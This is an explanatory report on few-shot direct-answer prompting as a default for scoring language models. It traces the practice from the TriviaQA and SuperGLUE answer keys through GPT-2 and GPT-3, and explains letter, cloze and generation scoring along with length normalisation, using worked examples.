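# Few-shot direct-answer prompting as a benchmark default, from GPT-3 and MMLU onwards

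## What is a few-shot direct-answer prompt, and how is it scored?

Few-shot direct-answer prompting tests a language model by giving it a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one. The tester reads the answer from what comes next, usually a single letter, word or number. The model can't write out any working first. This was the usual way to score language models for several years after 2020, including in early tests on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

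The rest of this report traces the convention from the question sets of 2017 to 2019 that led to it, through the 2020 papers on MMLU and on OpenAI's model GPT-3 that established it, to its use in shared software, leaderboards and the testing of chat assistants. It also examines what a few-shot direct-answer score captures about a model and what it misses.

### Tokens, models and examples

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. Given a starting text, called the prompt, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A single run produces only these probabilities, so to generate a sentence, a program has to pick a token, add it to the prompt and run the model again, repeatedly, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. Always picking the most probable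 token is called greedy decoding.

Every scoring method below therefore uses either the model's probabilities or the text it generates.

The type of model being tested also matters. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, from a very large collection of documents. It may follow a bare question with another question, because many documents contain lists of questions. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, has been trained further to follow requests and converse. It will normally answer, though often in its own style. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *My Answer is C* that such models may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer.

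For base models, the solution is to include solved examples that show what an answer looks like. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out the terms people still use. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples, a one-shot prompt contains one example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit into the model's input, which for GPT-3 typically meant 10 to 100. "Few" now tends to mean about five. A k-shot prompt has k solved examples.

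Brown and colleagues called the effect of these examples in-context learning. The name is slightly misleading, because the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) don't change and the examples act only as text before the question. The GPT-3 paper left open whether a model learns a new task this way or recognises a pattern it met in training. The practical reason for including examples is still that a short prompt can leave a base model with several plausible tasks to continue, and solved examples narrow them down, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026).

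### A two-shot prompt, line by line

Here is a short invented prompt with two solved examples:

```
Answer these questions about the natural world.

Question: Which of these animals lays eggs?
A. Horse
B. Bat
C. Dolphin
D. Hen
Answer: D

Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
A. Carbon dioxide
B. Helium
C. Neon
D. Argon
Answer: A

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
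B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The first line is an instruction. Many prompts do without one, since the solved examples carry most of the information about the task.

The two examples come next. Each has the word "Question:", the question, four lettered options, the word "Answer:", and one letter. They show the model the format, above all that a single capital letter follows "Answer:", but contain nothing that would help with the question about planets. The choice of letters also matters a little, because if both answers were D, the model might continue the run of Ds. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, uses five examples picked by hand, partly to avoid sets like four As and one B.

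The third question follows the same format but ends at "Answer:". A model that continues text would most naturally add another letter, and the correct one is B.

Spacing can interfere with this. Most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. In the prompt above, the "B" that labels Mercury and the "B" that should follow "Answer:" would often be different tokens. Gu and colleagues put a space before every option label so that the two match.

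### Letter scoring, cloze scoring and generation scoring

Letter scoring runs the model once on the prompt exactly as printed and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and all other tokens are ignored. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) set this rule for MMLU.

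Letter scoring takes little compute, but it relies on the model connecting each letter with the option beside it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) give an example in which GPT-3 failed to do this. When the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, its most probable letter was A, for pizza. When the order was reversed, the most probable letter was still A, which now stood for French beans. To measure the problem, they gave a model each question with the options in every possible order and recorded how often it chose the option it picked most often overall. With four options, a score near 25% means that the model hardly ties the letters to the options, and GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, scored close to that. A poor result under letter scoring may therefore come from a lack of subject knowledge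 or from trouble with lettered lists, and the score alone does not show which.

Cloze scoring avoids the letters by leaving the options out of the prompt. The prompt ends:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Answer:
```

The solved examples change to match, so that the first one ends in "Hen" instead of "D". The tester then appends each option in turn and computes how probable its full text is as a continuation. For an option y made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, following a prompt x, the calculation is a sum of logarithms:

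log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. In an invented example, suppose the tokeniser splits "Mercury" into "Merc", with probability 0.20, and "ury", with probability 0.95 after "Merc". "Mercury" then scores 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. If "Venus" is a single token with probability 0.15 and the other two planets score lower, "Mercury" counts as the model's answer. Each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so testers usually correct for length.

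Cloze scoring never shows the options together, so their order cannot affect the result. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) cites this as an advantage. But the method needs about one run of the model per option, whereas letter scoring needs one per question. An option such as "none of the above" also makes no sense when the model cannot see the others. More fundamentally, Robinson and colleagues object that the method mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of English. Asked which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*, a model may give the real line a low probability just because its wording is unusual.

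The choice between the two methods can change a score greatly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gu and colleagues measured the base model Llama 3 70B at 93.7% with letter scoring and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Qian and colleagues also tested a hybrid that lists the options without letters and then scores the full text of each.

Generation scoring uses the text the model writes rather than its probabilities. The model writes, usually by greedy decoding, until it reaches a stopping point such as a line break, and a program compares the text with the correct answer. For a multiple-choice question, the program looks for a letter. For a free-form question, the common rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the output is identical to an accepted answer after normalisation, which typically removes differences in capitalisation and punctuation. If the accepted answer is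 "Mercury", then "mercury." passes, but "the planet Mercury" fails.

That rule is crude, as its users know. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the many ways of wording the same idea. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Restricting the answer to a letter or a few words mostly removes this difficulty, which is a large part of the appeal of direct answers. Testers who want a less strict rule can give partial credit for overlapping words, as the GPT-3 paper did on some tasks.

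Evaluators can also score exact match from the model's probabilities, without generating text. Biderman and colleagues describe a version in their evaluation software that feeds the accepted answer through the model and checks whether each token was the most probable one at its position. If every token was, greedy decoding would have produced that answer word for word.

The choice of scoring method often depends on access. Many companies offer their models over the internet without revealing the probabilities, so only generation scoring is possible. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, reports probability-based scores for models with public weights and scores based on generated answers for closed ones. The choice can also depend on the type of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models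 and generation scoring for instruction-tuned ones.

### One model output, two verdicts

Letter scoring and generation scoring can give different results for the same question on the same run of the model. The following invented probabilities after "Answer:" in the planet question show how this can happen.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.10 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 |
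| The | 0.35 |
| every other token together | 0.05 |

Letter scoring compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D, which are 0.10, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. B has the highest, so the model gets the point. Generation scoring with greedy decoding starts with the most probable token overall, "The". The model might then write "The planet closest to the Sun is Mercury", which a program that checks for the single letter B will mark wrong.

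A more lenient program could search the sentence for the name of an option and award the point if it found the correct one. But the sentence might have ended in "Venus", which the table doesn't rule out. Cloze scoring would need new numbers because it uses a different prompt.

I would be odd to call either verdict a mistake.

Letter scoring measures whether the model ranks the right option above the other three, while generation scoring requires the model to produce that option in the expected form.

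Hugging Face illustrates the same split with a question on which the word "Zygote" is more probable than any of the four letters. The model gets a point under the original MMLU code but none under HELM, a Stanford test suite that compares generated text. Solved examples reduce such cases because they make the letters more probable.

Wang and colleagues measured this disagreement by giving MMLU questions to six instruction-tuned models without solved examples. They compared each model's most probable first letter with the answer in its written reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 34.9% by letter scoring and 41.0% by the written replies, so letter scoring gave the lower accuracy, unlike in the invented case. For Mixtral 8x7B, the two answers differed on only 9.0% of questions, and the accuracies were nearly equal.

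*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more extreme case. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked the model Qwen3-4B to pick one of five numbers as a forecast of how many readers would answer correctly. On 118 of 120 prompts, the model's most probable next token was an answer letter. The five permitted numbers together typically had a probability of about one in a quadrillion, yet the scoring rule still turned them into a forecast. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of all permitted answers, and treat a median total below one half as a warning. The invented planet question would pass this check, since the four letters have a total probability of 0.60, even though its most probable token is not a letter. Their other check, which records the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, would detect this.

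### Number of examples and presence of reasoning

Instead of answering directly, a model can first write out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compare the two approaches in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Both prompts contain a solved problem about tennis balls, whose answer is 11. In the direct prompt, the solution only states the answer. In the chain-of-thought prompt, it first calculates that two cans of three balls make six, then adds the original five. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It incorrectly answers 27 when given the direct prompt, but with the chain-of-thought prompt it writes out the subtraction and addition and gets the correct answer, 9.

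Both prompts are one-shot as printed. The usual labels give only the number of solved examples in a prompt, not whether those examples include reasoning, which is a separate choice.

| | Direct answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | The question and perhaps an instruction | The same, plus a line such as "Let's think step by step" |
| Several solved examples | "5-shot MMLU" in its traditional form | "8-shot GSM8K" in its usual form |

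Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, names 5-shot MMLU and 8-shot GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, as the standard tests of base models. The two prompts differ in more than the number of examples. The eight GSM8K examples usually include worked solutions, a practice that goes back to the eight that Wei and colleagues wrote by hand, while the five MMLU examples traditionally give only the letter of the correct answer.

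A benchmark's name also doesn't show whether the prompt was few-shot or direct-answer. Lambert reproduces the MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, an instruction-tuned model from 2024. It contains no solved examples and includes an instruction to reason concisely before giving the letter. The score is still called MMLU because the test uses the same questions from 2020.

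## Why did the question sets of 2017 to 2019 expect only a short answer?

Research groups adopted short answers before few-shot prompting, when they were building question sets for models trained separately on each task. Many of those models could only choose a label or mark a stretch of text, and the groups also needed a program that could grade thousands of outputs. Testers later reused the same questions and answer keys for larger language models, including those from TriviaQA, a 2017 collection of quiz questions, and SuperGLUE, a 2019 group of eight language tasks.

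### TriviaQA and its answer key

The most popular form of question answering at the time was reading comprehension, in which a system has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set the pattern with *SQuAD* by paying crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the smallest segment that answered each one. One benefit they noted was that such segments are easier to evaluate than free-form answers.

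A person who writes a question while looking at the passage that answers it tends to borrow the passage's wording. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, avoided this by collecting the questions before the evidence. They took question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped questions of fewer than four tokens. To find evidence, they sent each question, without its answer, to the Bing search engine, removed trivia sites from the results and downloaded the top ten pages. They also added Wikipedia articles about the people, places and things named in the question. They then threw out every document that didn't contain the answer, which left about 96,000 questions with six documents each on average.

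That last filter is rough, because a page can contain the right name without answering the question. An annotator checked a sample and found that the documents supported an answer for 75% to 80% of the questions.

The answers are short. In a sample of 200, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, 4% were numbers and 3% were other phrases. Having so many titles made grading easier, because Wikipedia records alternative names for its articles and Joshi and colleagues accepted any of these as correct, along with the answer from the quiz site.

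They took both of their metrics from SQuAD. A copy of the scoring script distributed with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, shows the steps. Besides capitals and punctuation, its normalisation removes extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the", and for exact match the output has to equal only one of the accepted answers. F1 uses the same normalisation but gives partial credit for shared words:

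precision = shared words ÷ words in the output

recall = shared words ÷ words in the accepted answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The script computes F1 against every accepted answer, keeps the highest value and averages over all questions.

One of the errors that Joshi and colleagues inspected was a confusion between "Napoleonic" and "Napoleonic Wars". If the output is "Napoleonic" and the accepted answer is "Napoleonic Wars", the exact-match score is 0. Precision is 1 because the only word in the output is correct, and recall is 0.5 because the output contains one of the two words in the accepted answer. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

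People lose points under these rules too. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of others and measured 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". *RACE* (2017), a reading test drawn from school examinations, objected that limiting answers to segments of the passage may be unrealistic, and that without fixed options researchers have to measure overlap instead of plain accuracy. It used multiple choice, which simplifies grading but reduces the answer to a choice among the options.

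### From open book to closed book

TriviaQA began as a reading test and became a test of what a model knows only after other researchers removed the documents that came with its questions. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) kept only the questions and accepted answers, because their system searched all of Wikipedia itself. They did the same with Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where they also dropped every answer longer than five tokens because, they explained, long answers often looked like extracts from a page rather than standard answers.

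Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, also removed the search. They compared the usual task to an open-book exam and called their own version closed-book question answering. The model receives only the question, so any correct answer has to come from what it stored in its parameters (weights) during training.

Their model was T5, a Google system that takes text as input and produces text as output. Its developers had trained it to fill in missing stretches of web documents. Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned it, continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. They fed in each training question with a short prefix naming the task, and adjusted the weights to make the literal text of the answer more probable. At test time they used greedy decoding and compared the output with the answer key.

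Larger models scored higher. On TriviaQA's development set, the questions set aside for checking progress, the version with 220 million parameters reached 23.8% exact match and the version with 11 billion reached 42.3%. Extra training on sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the larger version's score to 51.0%. Without using any documents, it came fairly close to the best document-searching system in the comparison, which scored 57.9%.

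Roberts and colleagues doubted the grading, however. They checked 150 Natural Questions answers that exact match had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. In 20 cases the model had worded a correct answer differently, such as "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" for "kate mulgrew". In another 20 the answer key lacked a valid answer, and 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or other context. Correcting for these problems raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8%. Exact match had worked tolerably for systems that copied answers out of a document, but it rejected correct answers much more often when a model wrote its own.

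A less obvious drawback of the change, as Roberts and colleagues point out, is that T5 gives only an answer, and may generate a plausible but made-up one when it is uncertain, whereas an open-book system typically gives some indication of the information it used. Brown and colleagues later ruled out fine-tuning on the questions as well when they tested GPT-3.

### SuperGLUE's eight tasks

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) tests understanding of a given text rather than recall of facts. It replaced GLUE, a group of nine tasks on which the best systems had overtaken non-expert humans within little more than a year. SuperGLUE's eight tasks are harder and come mostly from existing datasets.

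| Task | What the system receives | Expected output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | A passage and a question about it | Yes or no | 9,427 |
| CB | A short text and a claim taken from it | True, false or unknown | 250 |
| COPA | A sentence and two possible causes or effects | 1 or 2 | 400 |
| MultiRC | A paragraph, a question and several candidate answers | True or false for each candidate | 5,100 |
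| ReCoRD | A news article and a sentence with a name missing | A name from the article | about 101,000 |
| RTE | Two short texts | Whether the first implies the second | 2,500 |
| WiC | Two texts that share a word | Whether the word has the same sense | 6,000 |
| WSC | A sentence with a marked pronoun and noun | Whether the pronoun refers to the noun | 554 |

In seven of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, the system chooses between two or three labels. For MultiRC, it does this once for each candidate answer. In the eighth task, ReCoRD, it picks from the names in the article.

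Tasks with short answers can still be hard. One COPA item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether this happened because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut. The answer is just the option's number, 1, but choosing it takes some knowledge of how shadows work. MultiRC's questions require facts from several sentences. When the benchmark came out, a standard system averaged 69.0 points across the eight tasks, against an estimated 89.8 for humans.

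The outputs were short partly because of the rules for choosing tasks. Wang and colleagues required every task to have an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgement, which they said ruled out some text-generation tasks because the usual metrics were unreliable. They also preferred simple input and output formats, so that researchers wouldn't spend their effort on a special design for each task. They turned down candidates whose formats were too different, including QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation.

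### Labels suited fine-tuned models and leaderboards

The standard system on SuperGLUE was BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT converts a text into lists of numbers that represent its content, but it isn't designed to write text. To use it on a task such as BoolQ, Wang and colleagues added a small classifier that turns those numbers into a probability for each label. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on each task's training examples, for up to ten passes through the data.

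A system like this cannot write out its reasoning, so nobody had to decide whether to allow it. Nobody had to explain the format either, because the classifier could output only the permitted labels. It learned when to use each one from the training examples, which numbered from a few hundred to about 100,000 depending on the task. Reading comprehension systems were similarly limited. The strongest one that Joshi and colleagues tried on TriviaQA output two positions in a document, the start and end of the answer.

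The models' limits were only part of the explanation, since T5 could write any text and was still trained to give short answers. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) trained it on the labels that the datasets provided, so it learned to respond to classification tasks with a single word, such as "entailment" when one sentence implies another. They counted any output other than a permitted label as wrong. Their example was "hamburger", although they never saw a trained model do this. They also turned a task that asks for a similarity score between 1 and 5 into a choice among 21 numbers, by rounding to steps of 0.2.

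Leaderboards were the other main reason. SuperGLUE's organisers kept the correct answers to the test questions private. Research groups downloaded the questions, ran their systems and submitted predictions, at most twice a day and six times a month. Each system's overall score was the average of its task scores. Any system that could produce predictions was eligible, from a simple word-counting program to the largest neural network, and all of them could supply a bare label. Explanations would have needed a human to read every submission.

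*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of such test collections, describes how the field came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress in language processing. Researchers were used to basing broad claims about understanding on tables of short-answer results well before anyone put the questions into a few-shot prompt.

### GPT-2 answered without fine-tuning

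OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, links these datasets to the prompts of the following year. It was a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about eight million web documents. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues suspected that such text already contains many demonstrations of useful tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, and that a model that predicts the next word well enough might learn to perform them. They tested this by evaluating GPT-2 on existing datasets without changing its weights.

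GPT-2 was a base model, so the prompt was its only guide to the form and length of the answer. Fine-tuned systems didn't have this problem, because BERT's classifier always gave a valid label and T5 had been trained on thousands of answers of the right length.

To get summaries, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" ("too long, didn't read") after a news article. To get translations, they gave the model solved examples in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign, and counted the next sentence it generated as the translation. They also began the prompt for Natural Questions with example questions and answers, which they said helped the model "infer the short answer style of the dataset". This is already the prompt described in the previous section, and its purpose was to produce answers that exact match could grade.

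GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions, while systems that searched for documents answered 30% to 50%. The smallest model in the same series got no more than 1.0% right, which suggested that size mattered a great deal. On the 1% of questions where GPT-2 was most confident, its accuracy was 63.1%.

GPT-2 did much better on CoQA, a set of conversations, each about a passage. The prompt held the passage, the earlier questions and answers, and a final "A:" for the model to continue. GPT-2 reached 55 F1, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. One of its errors shows how much depended on the form of the answer. After a passage about the 2008 Olympic torch relay, which included an ascent of Mount Everest, the question was whether the relay had climbed any mountains. GPT-2 answered "Everest", which had no word in common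 with the four human answers on record, three of which were "yes" and one "unknown".

Radford and colleagues called all of these tests zero-shot, meaning that they hadn't altered the model. The translation and Natural Questions prompts would count as few-shot under the definitions that Brown and colleagues introduced a year later.

### What the answer keys left out

None of these datasets came with worked reasoning. A TriviaQA entry consists of a question, its accepted answers and some documents, and a SuperGLUE entry consists of a text and a label. Many quiz questions need little reasoning, such as "Who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*?" (Jack Higgins). But Joshi and colleagues estimated that 40% of TriviaQA's questions required combining several sentences of the Wikipedia evidence, and the accepted answers don't show how to do that.

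The metrics couldn't have credited reasoning anyway. Another TriviaQA question is what solid CO2 is commonly called. If a model replies "Solid CO2 is commonly called dry ice" and the accepted answer is "dry ice", exact match gives 0. Two of the reply's seven words match, so precision is 2/7, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.44. This correct sentence scores lower than the incomplete "Napoleonic" did, and every further word of explanation would lower its F1 more. On SuperGLUE, a correct label earns full marks whether the system worked it out or guessed.

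Researchers began to see a use for having models write text before the answer. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, another text-generating model, still struggled to answer questions without documents, and suggested explicitly asking models to recall relevant knowledge when answering.

To estimate human performance on BoolQ, SuperGLUE gave crowdworkers instructions that explained the answers to a few sample questions. One sample passage places badgers and wolverines in the same family, and the question is whether they are the same animal. The instructions give the answer as no, and add that two animals can belong to one family without being the same. The 9,427 training examples for the models give a yes or no answer without an explanation.

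## How did the GPT-3 paper test its model?

Brown and colleagues trained eight language models of the same basic design, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and called the largest GPT-3. In May 2020 they reported the models' results on more than two dozen existing datasets and several new tasks. They never changed a model's weights to suit a task, so all task-specific information had to be in the prompt.

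Brown and colleagues wanted an alternative to fine-tuning, which usually took thousands of labelled examples or more for each new task. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can also learn accidental patterns in it and score well without having the ability the dataset is supposed to test. People, however, can do most language tasks after a brief instruction or a couple of examples. GPT-2 had shown that a base model could do this to a limited extent, and Brown and colleagues tested whether a model more than 100 times larger could do it well.

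### How they built a prompt

For each test question, the GPT-3 paper drew K solved examples at random from the dataset's training set, separated them with one or two line breaks, and put the test question at the end. Questions from the same benchmark therefore usually had different examples, but in two SuperGLUE tasks, WSC and MultiRC, every question in the task had the same ones. The Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to, are a single set of 273 with no separate training set, so their examples had to come from the test set itself.

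The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, set the upper limit on K. It was 2,048 tokens for all eight models and typically held 10 to 100 examples. K was 100 for OpenBookQA (a set of school science questions), 64 for TriviaQA, 50 for arithmetic and 32 for SuperGLUE. K was only 5 for QuAC, where each example includes a long passage.

More examples usually helped, but not always, so when a dataset had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried a few values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set. A 64-shot score on such a dataset may depend on many more than 64 labelled examples, because they also used the development set's labels to choose K.

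*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) measured the effect of a similar choice, which prompt to use. Prompts picked without extra labelled data scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower, on average, than the best prompt picked with it. The paper concludes that earlier work had overestimated what language models can do from a few examples. Its figures don't apply directly to K, and trying a few values of K probably gives less of an advantage than searching through many prompts.

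An appendix to the GPT-3 paper prints a sample of the format for each task. The one for COPA, the SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, contains no question at all:

```
My body cast a shadow over the grass because
```

The model has to finish the sentence with either "the sun was rising" or "the grass was cut". Brown and colleagues replaced the dataset's numbered choice with ordinary English, which is closer to the text a base model has learned to continue.

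The format for ARC, the school science questions mentioned earlier, looks more like an exam:

```
Question: Which factor will most likely cause a person to develop a fever?
Answer:
```

The prompt leaves out the four options, which include "a bacterial population in the bloodstream" and "a leg muscle relaxing after exercise". None of the printed formats requires the model to answer with an option letter.

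For arithmetic, a one-shot prompt put together from two of the paper's own problems would be:

```
Q: What is 24 times 42?
A: 1008

Q: What is 95 times 45?
A:
```

The actual few-shot prompts had 50 solved problems instead of one.

The zero-shot and few-shot prompts sometimes differed in wording as well as in whether they included examples. For translation, the few-shot format was a sentence, an equals sign and its translation, much as in GPT-2's tests, while the zero-shot format asked in words for the translation of a sentence. A difference between the two scores can therefore come from the wording as well as the examples.

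### How they scored the answers

For multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues mostly used cloze scoring. When a task had only two labels, they gave the labels meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, and sometimes scored the task the same way.

The GPT-3 paper handled the Winograd puzzles differently. One reads "Grace was happy to trade me her sweater for my jacket" and adds that she thinks it "looks dowdy on her". The program replaced "it" first with "the sweater" and then with "the jacket", and compared the probability of "looks dowdy on her" after each. Both probabilities are for the same words, so neither option gains from being shorter or more common.

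For tasks with free-form answers, the model generated text by beam search, which keeps several partial answers, in this case four, and extends the most promising ones. This can find an answer that starts with a less probable word but is more probable as a whole, which greedy decoding would miss. A length penalty adjusted the comparison between shorter and longer answers. The paper scored answers with each dataset's standard metric, such as exact match, F1 or, for translation, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

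When a benchmark's test answers were private, the paper mostly reports development-set scores, because the model was often too large to run on the organisers' servers. The exceptions were SuperGLUE, TriviaQA and PIQA (a set of questions about everyday physics), for which Brown and colleagues submitted the largest model's few-shot answers.

### Three ways to compare options of different lengths

For most multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues corrected cloze scoring's bias towards short options by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. For an option y with m tokens after a prompt x:

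per-token score = log P(y | x) ÷ m

On ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE they found on the development set that another correction worked better. It divides the option's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a generic one, which consists only of "Answer: " or "A: ":

ratio = P(y | x) ÷ P(y | "Answer: ")

The ratio measures how much more probable the question makes the option. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction.

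The choice of correction matters in this invented example. The question is which material a magnet attracts, the right option is "iron", and the rival is "a sheet of glass".

| | Iron | A sheet of glass | Option picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 1 | 4 | |
| Log-probability after the question | −3 | −8 | Iron |
| Per-token score | −3 ÷ 1 = −3 | −8 ÷ 4 = −2 | A sheet of glass |
| Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | −7 | −9 | |
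| Logarithm of the ratio | −3 − (−7) = 4 | −8 − (−9) = 1 | Iron |

Iron has the higher raw score (−3 against −8), but the glass has the higher per-token score. Suppose the four tokens of "a sheet of glass" have log-probabilities of −1.6, −4.2, −0.1 and −2.1, which average −2. The word "of" is almost certain after "a sheet", so it barely changes the total but still counts as a full token in the average. Long phrases often contain predictable words like this, which raise their per-token scores.

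Scoring by the ratio makes iron the top answer again, because the question makes "iron" about 55 times (e⁴) as probable as it was after "Answer:" alone, and the glass only about 2.7 times (e¹) as probable.

EleutherAI, a research group that maintains evaluation software, raises a different objection to the per-token score in its note *multiple choice normalization*. The number of tokens depends on the tokeniser, so two models can divide the same option's score by different numbers. EleutherAI prefers to divide by the number of bytes, which in plain English text is the number of characters. Dividing by bytes would not have helped in the magnet example, where −3 ÷ 4 is −0.75 and −8 ÷ 16 is −0.5, so the glass still scores higher. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* reports that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours longer answers.

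Brown and colleagues didn't publish scores for the same dataset under more than one method. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, filled much of this gap by running GPT-3 without solved examples on a range of multiple-choice datasets. Their version of the ratio used a short text suited to each task in place of "Answer: ", such as "because" for COPA. These are some of their accuracies for the largest model, in per cent:

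| Dataset | Raw probability | Per-token score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| RACE, high-school part | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, scoring answers by the ratio instead of raw probability raises the same model's score by almost 25 points. In the GPT-3 paper, adding 100 solved examples raised the score by about a third as much, from 57.6% zero-shot to 65.4% few-shot.

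Holtzman and colleagues attribute the ratio's advantage to surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer share a fixed total probability. For example, when asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub". If the listed option is "whirlpool bath", it may then get a low probability even though it names the same thing. Dividing by the option's probability in a generic context compensates for an unusual wording.

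However, the ratio doesn't help when the generic probability is itself informative. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely ending to a description, and GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings. Many of them are strange whatever the description. Dividing by the generic probability removes much of this clue, which may be why the ratio did so badly there. The ARC-Easy result is harder to reconcile with the GPT-3 paper, since Brown and colleagues used a ratio for ARC and Holtzman and colleagues got their best result from the raw probability. The two groups used different generic texts, and Brown and colleagues may have chosen their method using prompts that contained solved examples.

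### What the examples added

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in per cent on seven datasets, with the best earlier result that the paper lists for each.

| Dataset | K in the few-shot prompt | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | 64 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
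| LAMBADA | 15 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag | 20 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 100 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |

GPT-3's most prominent result was on TriviaQA, where all three of its scores come from closed-book tests. With no examples, it did better than the best fine-tuned version of T5, which scored 60.5% on the same part of the dataset. With one example, it matched a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents.

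On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the examples nearly tripled the score. The examples answered other questions, so they are unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of their answers may have been unfamiliar to GPT-3. Their appendix includes a peculiar expected answer from Natural Questions. The question is who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, and the printed answer gives the actress's birth name, her dates of birth and death, and her professional name, Della Reese. A model that wrote only "Della Reese" would be marked wrong under exact match against that answer.

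LAMBADA shows most clearly how examples convey the form of an answer. It consists of passages whose last word is missing, chosen so that a reader needs the whole passage to guess it. A base model has no way of knowing that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so it also gives probability to words that would carry the sentence on. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by banning common words that tend to do so. Brown and colleagues instead turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise:

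```
Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob
```

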